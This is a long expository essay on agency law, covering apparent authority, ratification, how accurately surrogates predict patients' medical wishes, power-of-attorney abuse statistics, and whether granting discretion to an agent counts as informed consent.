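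The leading English case is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A director named Kapoor acted as managing director of a property company, although the board had never appointed him to that role. He hired a firm of architects, and the company later refused to pay them. According to the judgment, extracted on Tax Management India, the resolutions of one board meeting had no legal effect because only three directors attended, but the minutes were still good evidence of what was going on. The Court of Appeal made the company pay because the board had let Kapoor act as managing director, and managing directors commonly hire architects.

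Lord Justice Diplock set four conditions for holding a company to such a contract, and a Jersey appeal reported by BAILII later considered them. Someone must have told the outsider, in words or by conduct, that the agent had authority, and that person must have had actual authority to manage the business. The outsider must have relied on the representation, and the company's constitution must not have ruled the contract out. The board's conduct met these conditions, which Kapoor could not have done by vouching for himself. Maitland Chambers' *Racing UK Ltd v (1) Doncaster Racecourse Ltd* (2004) describes a later case in which the court used the same reasoning to hold a council to an agreement that a racecourse company's chief executive had no actual authority to make.

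### Secret limits and dismissed agents

A limit that the principal keeps private can't make it unreasonable for an outsider to believe the agent has authority. In a nineteenth-century insurance case that went to the U.S. Supreme Court, the trial court told the jury that an agent's powers were presumably as wide as the business entrusted to him. The insurer wanted a particular form of receipt for premiums, but a policyholder who didn't know that could rely on a different one. A limit that the principal discloses can make the outsider's belief unreasonable. In *Overbrooke Estates Ltd v Glencombe Properties Ltd*, as described by isurv, the sellers had printed in the auction catalog that the auctioneers had no authority to make any representation about the property, so a bidder who had read the catalog could hardly claim to have believed otherwise.

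Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Suppose a mill dismisses its flour salesman and tells nobody. He then sells flour to a baker who knew he worked for the mill, a hotel to which he shows the mill's signed letter of appointment, and a grocer who has only his word. Under an illustration with similar facts in the older Restatement, which Rasmusen discusses, the baker and the hotel can enforce their contracts against the mill, but the grocer cannot. The mill could have warned its customers and taken back the letter, but it had no way to warn everyone the salesman might meet.

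Rasmusen thinks the cost of preventing mistakes explains most of these rules. In his model, the principal spends *c*ₚ on choosing, instructing and checking the agent, and the outsider spends *c*ₜ on asking questions. The probability of a mistake, *f*(*c*ₚ, *c*ₜ), falls as either spends more, and a mistake costs *X*. If an agent is used at all, the best outcome minimizes *c*ₚ + *c*ₜ + *f*(*c*ₚ, *c*ₜ)*X*. The outsider has no reason to be careful if the principal is always bound, and the principal has none if every mistaken contract is cancelled. Splitting the loss gives both some reason, but too little. Rasmusen would therefore have courts put the loss on whoever could have prevented the mistake more cheaply, usually the principal, who picked the agent.

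But sometimes the outsider bears the loss. Around 1950, an auction company called Brand disposed of two diamond rings despite written orders not to sell them without permission. One went to Nelson, who had lent Brand money and knew that one of its checks had bounced. A New Jersey court would not let him have the ring. Jane Zendman, an ordinary customer, bought the other, which its owner had let Brand put on public display. A New York court let her keep it.

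A case about the mining company Anaconda fits Rasmusen's theory less well. Anaconda's treasurer, who was secretly working with a borrower, guaranteed a loan in the company's name. The lender couldn't collect from Anaconda, mainly because such guarantees were not part of the company's usual business. Yet the court accepted that further questions about the treasurer's authority would have gone to the treasurer himself, whose job was to answer them. The lender could not easily have discovered the truth. He could only have noticed that the deal was odd and turned it down. Rasmusen's theory explains the result only if turning down an odd deal counts as taking care.

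### When the principal has shown the outsider nothing

A principal who has done nothing to suggest that an agent has authority can still be liable by estoppel. Section 2.05 applies when the principal carelessly causes an outsider's mistaken belief that the agent is acting for the principal, or knows of the belief and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it, and the outsider acts on it. In a 1927 case, a club's secretary ordered supplies for a restaurant company that operated in the club's building. The club regularly received copies of the bills and ignored them, so it could not later deny that the secretary was acting for it. According to Rasmusen, estoppel normally lets the outsider recover only the losses that the mistake caused, not the expected profit from the deal, and the principal can't use estoppel to enforce the deal against the outsider.

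An outsider may not know that there is a principal. In *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), brewers owned a beer house in Stockton-on-Tees and employed its former owner, Humble, to manage it, with his name still over the door. The brewers had forbidden him to buy anything except bottled ales and mineral waters, but he bought cigars and Bovril on credit from a supplier who thought the business was his. The court made the brewers pay the supplier £22 12s. 6d.

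The brewers' liability can't rest on apparent authority, since the supplier had no beliefs about them. Section 2.06 reaches the same result by barring an undisclosed principal from relying on instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected if he had known about the principal. The supplier gets a windfall, because he had trusted only Humble to pay and can now sue the brewers too. But the brewers had set up a business that looked like Humble's own, and they were better placed than the supplier to control what Humble ordered.

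American drafters once tried to cover such cases with a single broad doctrine. DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* traces it to arguments in the 1920s over hypotheticals, such as one in which a grocery manager buys sugar after his employer has told him not to. Floyd Mechem, who was drafting the first Restatement, thought the employer should not have to pay a seller who had never heard of the business. His adviser Warren Seavey disagreed. Seavey took over after Mechem's death, and the second Restatement (1958) recognized an "inherent agency power" that came from the agency relationship alone.

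The doctrine's flaw was that it didn't depend on what the outsider believed. In 2000 an Indiana court used it to hold a company to a contract its president had signed, even though the other side knew from earlier deals that he needed the board's approval. The 2006 Restatement dropped the doctrine. Under the new rules, putting someone in a manager's job is itself a manifestation, so a seller who reasonably relies on that position can still hold the employer to the sugar contract.

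### Adopting an unauthorized act

A principal who learns of an unauthorized act can ratify it, which gives it the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The author whose letter arrived late would probably ratify the publishing contract. But DeMott points out that the power to ratify works like an option, since the author could first look for a better offer. American law partly offsets this advantage by letting the publisher withdraw before she ratifies. Under English law, her ratification binds the publisher even if it has already withdrawn. Most legal systems also stop her from keeping the advance while rejecting the deadline.

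Ratification requires knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025) tells jurors to look for a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events." Under the California Civil Code's *Section 2314*, a principal who ratified with imperfect knowledge of the material facts may rescind the ratification. DeMott adds that a ratification must identify the conduct it covers.

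In *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping that payment. The court would not find clear ratification without further investigation, because the client had not signed anything stating that taking the payment would ratify the settlement.

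The menagerie's owner, by contrast, had to accept tapirs he had never imagined, because he had told his manager to spend $100,000 as she saw fit. Suppose instead that she bought them on Monday without authority, and on Tuesday, not knowing what she had bought, he told her that whatever it was was fine. This approval would probably not bind him. He knows equally little in both cases, so why should it matter whether he speaks before or after the purchase?

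One reason is that by Tuesday she can tell him about the tapirs, which nobody could have done when he gave her the money. A rule requiring knowledge of future purchases would put an end to delegation. This explains why the law can require more knowledge after the event, but not why it should if he is content not to know.

A better reason is that his approval has a different effect once she has acted. When he grants the authority, he doesn't need to know what she will choose, because she still has to use her judgment on his behalf. By Tuesday she has already acted, so his approval can't guide her. It would mainly make him liable for something she had no right to do, and perhaps excuse her for doing it. She also knows what happened and has a strong incentive to describe it favorably. An agent who wants to buy from her own principal must disclose the facts for much the same reason.

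The gap is also smaller than it looks, because the owner doesn't need to foresee the consequences in either case. To ratify, he needs to know which animals his agent bought and on what terms, but not whether they will thrive or whether anyone will pay to see them.

The rule is harder to defend when a principal knows he is missing facts and adopts the agent's act anyway, perhaps because he has trusted the agent for ten years. He seems to have accepted the risk. A case described in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) is consistent with this view. A company was not bound by its agent's unlawful text-message advertising because it neither knew of the violation nor had information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. A company that had such information and chose not to investigate might have been bound.

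### The agent's liability to each side

An agent who exceeds actual authority breaches a duty to the principal under section 8.09, even if he didn't realize it. The cotton buyer's principal could therefore try to recover his loss from the buyer after paying the seller. But a principal can lose this claim by ratifying what the agent did. In 1972 the California Supreme Court held that a man who had forged a woman's signature in connection with a loan owed her nothing, because she had ratified the forgeries. A jury had awarded her $30,000. American law makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. If an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can claim in the bankruptcy and still sue the agent.

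The agent's liability to the outsider usually arises when the principal is not bound. Someone who makes a contract in another's name implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so, and must compensate the outsider if he doesn't, even if he meant well. Estates Gazette reports a case in which a solicitor took a risk to help his clients and had to bear the loss on a house sale. The judge measured the loss by the house's value at the date of judgment, which was considerably higher than when the sale should have been completed, and was "less than happy" with the result. If apparent authority or ratification binds the principal, the outsider gets the contract he was promised and ordinarily has no such claim. An agent who conceals his principal, as Humble did, is personally bound by the contract as well.

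LawTeacher's *Actual authority and apparent authority* quotes Diplock's statement in *Freeman & Lockyer* that actual and apparent authority are "quite independent of one another." The cotton case shows why they must be independent. The seller won because of what the principal had led sellers to believe, but the principal's claim against his agent would depend on what he had told the agent in private. The principal could therefore be bound to pay the seller 40 cents a pound and still prove, in a second lawsuit against the agent, that he had never approved the price.

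## How often do trusted agents misjudge or misuse broad powers?

Trusted agents can fail through honest misjudgment or through abuse. A daughter who manages her father's money and medical care makes an honest misjudgment if she agrees to a ventilator because she wrongly believes he would want one. If she took reasonable care, she has probably breached no duty. Spending his savings on her own kitchen, however, is abuse. Research on honest misjudgment mostly concerns medical treatment, while much of the evidence on abuse concerns money, so figures for one can't be used to estimate the other.

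### Predicting a patient's choice

When a patient can't make a medical decision, a surrogate usually makes it. The surrogate may be an agent the patient appointed or the next of kin. American surrogates are instructed to use "substituted judgment," which means making the choice the patient would have made. This is close to the rule that an agent should act on the principal's wishes as the agent reasonably understands them.

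An unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate chose correctly, so researchers put hypothetical questions to people who can still answer, and ask their surrogates separately to predict the answers. In one example, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. Both are asked whether the staff should try to revive the patient if his heart stops.

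Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, searched the medical literature and found 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates were right in 68 percent of 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and pairs who had already discussed the patient's wishes did no better than pairs who hadn't.

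Whether 68 percent is a good score depends on how much patients differ. If 80 out of 100 patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always answers "refuse" will be right 80 percent of the time. The same three researchers tested a rule of roughly this kind in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Their rule assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. (Both scores exceed 68 percent, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios.)

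The comparison is rough, since many scenarios gave no odds of recovery and the researchers had to judge whether the outlook sounded good or bad. The surrogates and the rule could also have scored equally while being wrong about different patients. A wife may correctly predict her husband's unusual wishes when the rule would not, while other surrogates miss ordinary wishes that the rule gets right. But on average, knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage over a rule based on what most Americans want.

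Later studies have found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review of 34 articles, reports accuracy rates from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71 percent. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) uses a Swiss survey of people aged 50 and over, in which 667 respondents described their own end-of-life wishes and then what they thought their partner wanted. Their guesses exactly matched their partner's answers between 35 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the question.

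Exact matching is a harsh test, because it counts "very important" as wrong when the partner said "important." Even on a looser test that ignored such differences, 42 percent misjudged whether their partner cared about choosing where to die. People did best at predicting whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment if there was little hope of recovery. On that question, 81 percent were right and about a tenth said they had no idea. But nearly 95 percent of respondents wanted to forgo the treatment, so giving that answer for everyone would have been more accurate.

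More than 80 percent of the respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well, but their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. On the 11 general questions, those who felt they knew the wishes very well averaged about two-thirds of a correct answer more than those who said they knew little.

Surrogates' own wishes probably explain some of their errors. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that people believe they should respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. This may bias surrogates in a consistent direction. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compared patients' preferences with their relatives', and when the two disagreed about pursuing treatment, the relatives favored it 88.5 percent of the time. The relatives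 weren't necessarily trying to predict the patient's answer, but if surrogates' errors do lean the same way, consulting a second relative may not correct the first one's mistake.

### Does discussion help?

The 2006 review found no benefit from discussion, but a larger and more structured trial has since found some. Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, randomly assigned 42 American dialysis clinics to either their usual practice or a guided conversation between each patient and the patient's chosen surrogate. A trained clinic staff member led the conversation, which typically took an hour, and many pairs returned for a shorter second session.

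Before and after, the patient and surrogate separately said what the goal of care should be in two situations, a severe complication and advanced dementia. They counted as agreeing only if they gave the same answer in both, and a shared "I am not sure" didn't count. In the conversation group, agreement rose from 42 percent of pairs at the start to 61 percent two weeks after the conversation. In the usual-care group, it rose from 39 to 50 percent, perhaps because the questions themselves got people talking. The conversation therefore seems to have added about seven percentage points, and almost four in ten pairs still disagreed after it.

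Even that gain may be slightly overstated. In the conversation group, 49 of the 231 pairs had no follow-up result on agreement, compared with 8 of 195 in the other group, and the missing pairs may have been the ones least willing to talk. The surrogates were very confident at the start of the trial, averaging at least 3.6 out of 4, even though fewer than half of them agreed with the patient.

Other results are weaker. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) reports on 58 pairs of patients and surrogates at a Portuguese hospital. A month after a doctor led a discussion of the patient's wishes, agreement between patient and surrogate had improved on 8 of 12 questions, compared with 3 of 12 without the discussion, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates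 Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* reports that people who had talked with their partners about the end of life felt more confident of making the right decision, but were no more likely to decide as they thought their partner would.

That combination is worrying in an agent because an agent's authority depends on a *reasonable* belief, and people who feel sure have little reason to ask. A guided conversation that makes them compare their answers is probably more useful than a general assurance that they have "talked about it."

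### Do patients want surrogates to follow their stated wishes?

*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares these studies to the "Newlywed Game," a television quiz in which spouses guess each other's answers. It argues that researchers' preoccupation with accuracy has kept them from seeing how surrogates decide. A mismatch is a failure only if the patient wanted the surrogate to give the same answer the patient would, yet the studies count every mismatch as an error.

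In *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013) asked people whether a future surrogate could go against their stated wishes about taking part in medical research. Most would allow it. Even for a high-risk gene transfer study, 71 percent of those who had deliberated about the subject said a month later that they would allow it.

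Volunteering for research differs from staying on a ventilator, and a sizable minority did not want to give the surrogate this freedom. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, estimates that 54 percent of patients prefer a surrogate to decide, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 90 percent. It describes older Korean and Japanese adults as mostly preferring to leave medical decisions to their families, and Western patients as more inclined to decide for themselves or share the decision.

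A patient who gives a surrogate some freedom may still care about accuracy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes that patients in earlier research strongly supported using algorithms to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for that paper, 21 also liked the idea, but a recurring view among them was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Patients might disagree, and the surrogates were hardly neutral about their own role.

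A patient can reasonably want both accuracy and judgment. Suppose a man tells his wife he would never accept dialysis, because he is picturing years of it. Later, a car crash leaves him unconscious, and his doctors expect him to need dialysis for three weeks and then recover. If he gave her some freedom, she can consent to the dialysis without betraying him, because she knows something he didn't know when he spoke. If he told her to follow his words whatever happened, consenting is much harder to defend.

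His wishes might also have changed by then. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life care preferences in ways that were hard to predict. A surrogate who knew what a patient wanted last year could therefore be wrong today. Accuracy is a good measure of success when a patient wants the surrogate to repeat a settled answer, but it doesn't show whether a surrogate who was asked to use judgment used it well, which is much harder to test with a questionnaire.

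### Abuse in England and Wales

The best official figures on misuse come from the Office of the Public Guardian, the agency that registers enduring and lasting powers of attorney in England and Wales. Its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) counts 10,620,245 powers on the register. The agency received 13,183 concerns that year, 17 percent more than the year before, and accepted 3,645 of them for investigation. Of the 2,982 investigations it closed, some of which had begun earlier, 13 percent led to action in the Court of Protection.

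| 2025–26 | Number | Per 100,000 registered powers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 13,183 | 124 |
| Accepted for investigation | 3,645 | 34 |
| Closed with court action | about 390 | about 4 |

Both counts behind the last row are too high to give the rate of abuse. The count of cases includes complaints about court-appointed deputies, who aren't attorneys. The count of powers is inflated because many donors register a power years before they need it, and one person can have separate powers for money and for health. A better denominator would be the number of attorneys now acting for donors who can no longer supervise them, but the annual report doesn't give that number.

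Many cases also never become investigations. The Office of the Public Guardian can't investigate if the donor still has capacity or has died, or if the power has been revoked or the attorney has stepped down (*Investigations at OPG*, 2026). Under these rules, a complaint from the charity in George Ferrara's case would have come too late for the agency because Ferrara had already died, though the police or a court might still have acted.

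The agency took no further action in 82 percent of the investigations it closed, but some of the attorneys in those cases may have done something wrong. The figure includes cases with no evidence of wrongdoing, problems that the investigation itself resolved, and cases where the agency lost its power to act, for example because the donor died. Investigations took an average of 198 working days, about nine months, and some elderly donors will not live that long.

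Some of these attorneys were neither dishonest nor mistaken about what the donor wanted. In one case, a care home tried to evict a donor over unpaid fees. Investigators found that the attorneys were too overwhelmed to decide whether to sell the donor's house or defer the payments against its value. In another case, attorneys would not produce accounts, and bank records showed that the donor was in debt. The investigators upheld the concerns about misappropriated money, and there was evidence that the attorneys had neglected the donor's care. The court revoked both powers.

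Comparisons between years also need care. The agency first reported 3,465 closed investigations for 2024–25, then revised the figure to 2,959 after finding that it had included older cases. Stanyer notes in the *Law Gazette* that the annual report's presentation can vary with the statistics the agency collects and publishes. The agency links the rise in concerns to the growing number of powers and greater public awareness, so the rise needn't mean attorneys have become less honest.

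The largest uncertainty is how much abuse stays hidden. The true number of abusive attorneys could be twice the number the agency knows about or fifty times that number, depending on whether it learns of half of them or one in fifty. The annual report doesn't show what share it learns of. Abuse can stay hidden because the attorney controls the bank statements that would reveal a theft, and the donor may have dementia.

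### The American figures

American data are poorer still. The National Institute of Justice's *Financial Exploitation of the Elderly* (2013) says that the country has no national system for tracking such cases. It cites a 1998 study in which financial abuse made up about 12 percent of the elder abuse reported in 1993 and 1994, and 30 percent of substantiated reports to adult protective services in 1996, excluding self-neglect. These shares of reported abuse don't show how many older people are financially exploited or how many agents take their money.

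The Center for Retirement Research's *Elderly Report Financial Abuse by Kids* estimates that 5 percent or more of older Americans are financially exploited, mostly by relatives and especially by adult children. This estimate has a more useful denominator, but it covers much more than powers of attorney. For example, it includes a grandson who takes cash from his grandmother's purse but isn't her agent. NCEA's *Elder Financial Exploitation Trusted Others* (2026) treats misuse of authority as a separate method from stealing or pressure, but groups agents with court-appointed guardians and conservators.

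The English figure of 34 investigations per 100,000 powers counts cases that reached an agency, while the American figure of 5 percent of older people estimates how many suffered any kind of financial exploitation. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that English attorneys are more honest than American agents. Calculating a rate for American agents would require knowing how many powers of attorney are in use, and the National Center for State Courts (2013) describes these as private documents that agents can use with little or no oversight.

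### Authority without accuracy

Surrogates wrongly predict patients' wishes about a third of the time on the medical questions that researchers have studied most. Shalowitz and his colleagues concluded that their data undermine the claim that surrogates should be relied on because they can predict what patients want. The law still treats delegation as valid, and people in England and Wales applied to register 1,589,500 powers of attorney in 2025–26.

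The 1 percent rule doesn't have as good a claim to decide as the patient's wife just because it is as accurate. Under agency law, even a neighbor who happened to guess better than she did would have no authority, because the patient never appointed him. She also wouldn't lose her authority whenever she made a reasonable mistake. The patient may have cared about who made the decision as well as what it was.

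But the popularity of powers of attorney is weak evidence that donors accept this rate of error. Under Hoffmann's four points, a donor can make a valid appointment without understanding how often her attorney is likely to misread her wishes. If she resembles the Swiss couples, she probably overestimates how well he knows her wishes.

The arrangement's legitimacy must therefore rest partly on the donor's choice of agent and on the duties and supervision that come with the appointment. A duty of loyalty helps more against misuse than against misjudgment. It gives the daughter a reason not to spend her father's savings on her kitchen, and gives a court grounds to make her repay them if she does. It does much less to prevent her mistake about the ventilator, because she was loyal to him when she agreed to it. She needed to know what he wanted, and the dialysis trial suggests that even an hour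 of guided conversation would have improved her chances of knowing only modestly.

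## Is authorizing discretion a form of informed consent?

A father who appoints his daughter to make his medical decisions has agreed to something, but not to the ventilator she later approves. There are three main accounts of what he agreed to. He may have given informed consent to her having the power to decide. He may have given consent that was poorly informed but still valid because of the protections around it. Or he may have done something other than consent, with its own rules and justification. On the first account, he needs a good explanation of the power and not much else, while on the second it matters more whether the protections work.

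### Consent to a power

A person can consent under a description, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term, as specific as "removing my gallbladder" or as broad as "deciding on my treatment if I can't." The father is well informed about the second if he knows what the power covers, when it applies, and that his daughter may use it in ways he would dislike. Under the four points in *Re K*, an English donor must understand roughly the same things.

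The philosopher Mark Sheehan defended a view of this kind in a 2011 article about donating samples for research. He argued that broad and specific consent differ in the kind of choice the person makes, and that a broad choice can meet the ordinary standards of informed consent.

Nobody ever knows everything about what they agree to, which supports this view. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich give the example of Miguel, who receives an experimental vaccine in a trial. The organizers are running the trial to find out whether the vaccine is safe and effective, so they can't tell him beforehand, yet most people think he can validly consent.

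A description of what someone is consenting to can be made so broad that anyone would understand it. A surgeon might ask a patient to agree to "whatever I decide to do," and she would understand every word. If that made her consent informed, surgeons would never need to explain an operation. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) also treats consent as a way of empowering someone, for example by giving up moral objections to what they do, but only if they act "as specified," and a general power of attorney specifies very little.

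### What the person had in mind

In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor (2024) rejects the usual reason for telling patients about risks, which is that ignorance makes their choices less autonomous. His example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and knew raccoons only from cartoons, so he thought they were three to five inches long. When he met ordinary raccoons in America, he called the police to report monsters. Taylor thinks Seamus acted autonomously because autonomy is self-direction, and Seamus directed his own actions even though his belief about raccoons was false.

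Deception is different from mere ignorance. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient will refuse any drug with sexual side effects, so she lies about them to get him to take it. She has taken over his decision. Now suppose another doctor, who doesn't care whether he takes the drug, gives him a list that omits those side effects out of laziness. The patient is just as ignorant, but according to Taylor he still makes his own decision.

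Consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. A woman whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking it involves only a tube down her throat. Her decision is autonomous, but on Taylor's account she doesn't consent to the incision. The more events differ from what a person had in mind, the less likely she is to have consented to them, even if they pleasantly surprise her.

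The menagerie owner didn't consent to the tapirs if he had striped animals in mind, but he did agree to what happened if he had in mind that his manager would choose. Both descriptions seem true, so he can sensibly say that he never agreed to tapirs and still accept that he has to pay for them.

The biopsy patient also had a false belief, whereas the owner knew that he didn't know which animals he would get. Arnon Keren and Ori Lev, whom Taylor discusses, hold that false beliefs compromise autonomy and ignorance doesn't. Taylor thinks neither does, but their distinction is useful for judging grants of authority. A donor who thinks her attorney can only pay bills is mistaken about the power itself, and may not have granted what the document describes. If she knows that he could sell her house but not whether he will, she has no false belief about the power.

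### Ignorance that nobody can cure

Psychedelic-assisted therapy may change people's values and personality. Jacobs argues in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* that patients therefore can't judge beforehand whether the result will fit their values. They have to take a "leap of faith" about who they will be afterwards, so their consent to these changes can't be informed.

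Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients often know enough, because they know that they want to change their present condition and that the therapy offers an effective way to do it. He has also defended informed consent more generally where ignorance is irreducible, meaning that only going through the treatment can remove it. A doctor can tell the patient that some effects are unknowable, and the patient can understand that and decide whether to take the chance. The doctor has no duty to disclose what nobody can know. If such ignorance made consent impossible, a rule meant to protect patients' choices would require doctors to refuse these treatments to people who want them.

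In their published response, *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) discuss this defense, including the problem that a treatment can change the person as well as what the person knows. That problem is hard to answer with evidence because, as Villiger recognizes, people may be content with a result because the experience changed what they value. Most surrogate mothers don't regret the arrangement, for example, but this may not show that they knew what they were agreeing to. Similarly, if therapy gives a patient a personality she would once have disliked, her delight with it is not much evidence that she understood the treatment.

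Villiger's argument justifies only part of a principal's ignorance. It justifies the menagerie's owner lacking information when he hands over the money, but not his manager staying silent once she has picked the animals and could call him.

### Protection in place of information

In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), the philosopher Etye Steinberg considers AI services that can change how they work over time. A user who clicks "I agree" can't know what the service will be like later, so she can't know what she is agreeing to. Steinberg calls this **radical ignorance**. He concludes that informed consent to certain kinds of AI is impossible, and asks what else could make consent to them valid.

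*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes a medical version of the problem, in which an AI system could keep learning after a hospital installs it. A returning patient might get treatment that differs from the first time, or from what another hospital offers. The system might have lost abilities or developed a bias, and the manufacturer may be unable to state the risks of the version used to treat the patient. A standard leaflet might therefore not be enough for informed consent.

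Steinberg then points out that people are also radically ignorant in other settings where their consent nevertheless seems good, so ignorance alone can't explain why consent fails. He argues that imperfectly informed consent can be valid under certain institutional conditions that protect autonomy. On the *Etye Steinberg* page of the research project Liberalism Rekindled, he describes these conditions as background norms. He thinks that understanding them could help people design institutions in which such consent is valid.

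The argument depends on accepting that consent in the everyday cases is valid. Someone as strict as Jacobs could reply that consent in those cases is defective too, and that people have merely got used to it. But that reply would cast doubt on a great many ordinary arrangements.

Wilkinson and Levy argue in *Scaffolding informed consent* (2024) that exercising autonomy depends heavily on outside support for what people know and understand. They compare this support to scaffolding. A patient who relies on a competent doctor and a regulated hospital is using that support to make a choice. If they are right, an institution can help someone exercise autonomy rather than merely compensate for its absence.

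But an institution can protect a person without protecting his autonomy. The court in Northern Ireland kept JG's £3 million safe, but he spent two years unable to use his swimming pool. To protect his autonomy, an institution would also have to let him choose who managed his money and replace that person. The legal protections that Hoffmann relied on in *Re K* supplemented the donor's own choice of attorney.

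### A donation to studies that don't exist yet

Medical research offers a good test of these views. A woman has a tumor removed and lets the hospital keep the leftover tissue in a biobank, which stores samples for research. In twenty years, scientists might use it to study a disease that nobody has described yet. She can't consent to each study now, and finding her again each time would be expensive. With **broad consent**, she instead agrees to a system of governance that sets out who may use the tissue, for what kinds of research, and who must approve each study.

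The American federal rules on such consent require a general description of the types of research, detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. Unless the researchers plan to tell donors about particular studies, they must also warn donors that they won't be told the details and might have refused some of the studies if asked. This is close to what Villiger recommends, because donors learn what information they won't have.

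The Icelandic philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason, writing in 2004 about his country's planned health database, objected that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. He thought it misleading to speak of informed consent to unspecified research. A donor might support cancer research and be appalled to learn that her cells had helped someone study the genetics of intelligence. On Taylor's account, too, she probably didn't consent to a study very unlike anything she had in mind.

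In 2006, Mats Hansson and colleagues defended broad consent, provided that the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies. Like Steinberg's approach, their defense relies on the institution for much of the protection. Sheehan, by contrast, thinks the donor can be fully informed about the choice she is making, which is to let others select the studies.

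*Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs to research* reports an experiment in which members of the public judged the consent of a donor called Jane, who had received specific information, broad information or none. They rated how strongly they agreed that her consent was valid on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were 6.49, 5.79 and 4.87 respectively. People therefore thought broad consent was worse than specific consent but still valid. Even with no information the average was above the midpoint, which suggests either that people are quite tolerant or that they approve of donating to research. Their opinions can't settle whether Jane's consent was valid, but they fit the idea that consent can become less informed without suddenly becoming worthless.

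A newer proposal, "demonstrated consent," would give donors more information after they donate. A blockchain would record what researchers do with each sample, and a generative AI model would explain the record to the donor. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (2025) is one of several commentaries on the idea. The donor would get some of the information that an agent has a duty to give a principal. This would be most useful while she could still withdraw her tissue, since tissue already used in a study can't be returned.

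A biobank, however, is not the donor's agent. Its scientists work to advance research and don't have to ask what she would want studied. She can withdraw, but she can't instruct them to study breast cancer. Broad consent is therefore good evidence that a person can validly agree to unlisted uses of something, but weaker evidence about letting another person act in her name.

### Permission, and the power to bind

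The tissue donor permits researchers to use her tissue, which would have wronged her if they hadn't asked. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) gives the example of someone who lets a friend borrow a car. Consent removes the friend's duty not to take it. Promising, by contrast, creates a new duty. Philosophers call consent and promising **normative powers**, meaning abilities to change people's rights and duties by forming certain intentions and perhaps communicating them.

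The menagerie's owner permits his manager to spend his money, which she would otherwise have no right to do, and he also gives her the power to bind him to contracts. When she signs one for tapirs, he owes the dealer the price, and the dealer can sue him for it. The tissue donor takes on no such debt to a laboratory by consenting. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld described agency in 1913 as a grant of legal powers to the agent that exposes the principal to changes in his legal position.

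This is the best argument that granting authority is distinct from consent. It would explain why the law doesn't expect a principal to have the information that a surgeon must give a patient. People often take on obligations without knowing what they will cost. A man who promises to look after his neighbor's dog for a year is bound by that promise even though he doesn't know what the vet will charge.

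The argument needs one correction, because agents don't always create obligations. The daughter who approves a ventilator gives the doctors permission on her father's behalf, but he owes nobody anything new. She and the manager can each exercise somebody else's powers, whether to consent, promise or buy. Authorizing an agent gives them the power to consent or promise on one's behalf, which is different from consenting or promising oneself.

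Calling the authorization of discretion a separate power doesn't show what a person must know to use it. Renzo criticizes philosophers who try to settle how consent works by comparing it with promising or abandoning property, because the choice of comparison tends to presuppose the answer. He suggests asking why the power to consent is valuable. People value being able to appoint agents largely because it lets them act in matters they don't have the time, skill or health to handle themselves. They could still do this if they had to understand whom they were appointing and to do what, but not if they had to foresee the agent's choices.

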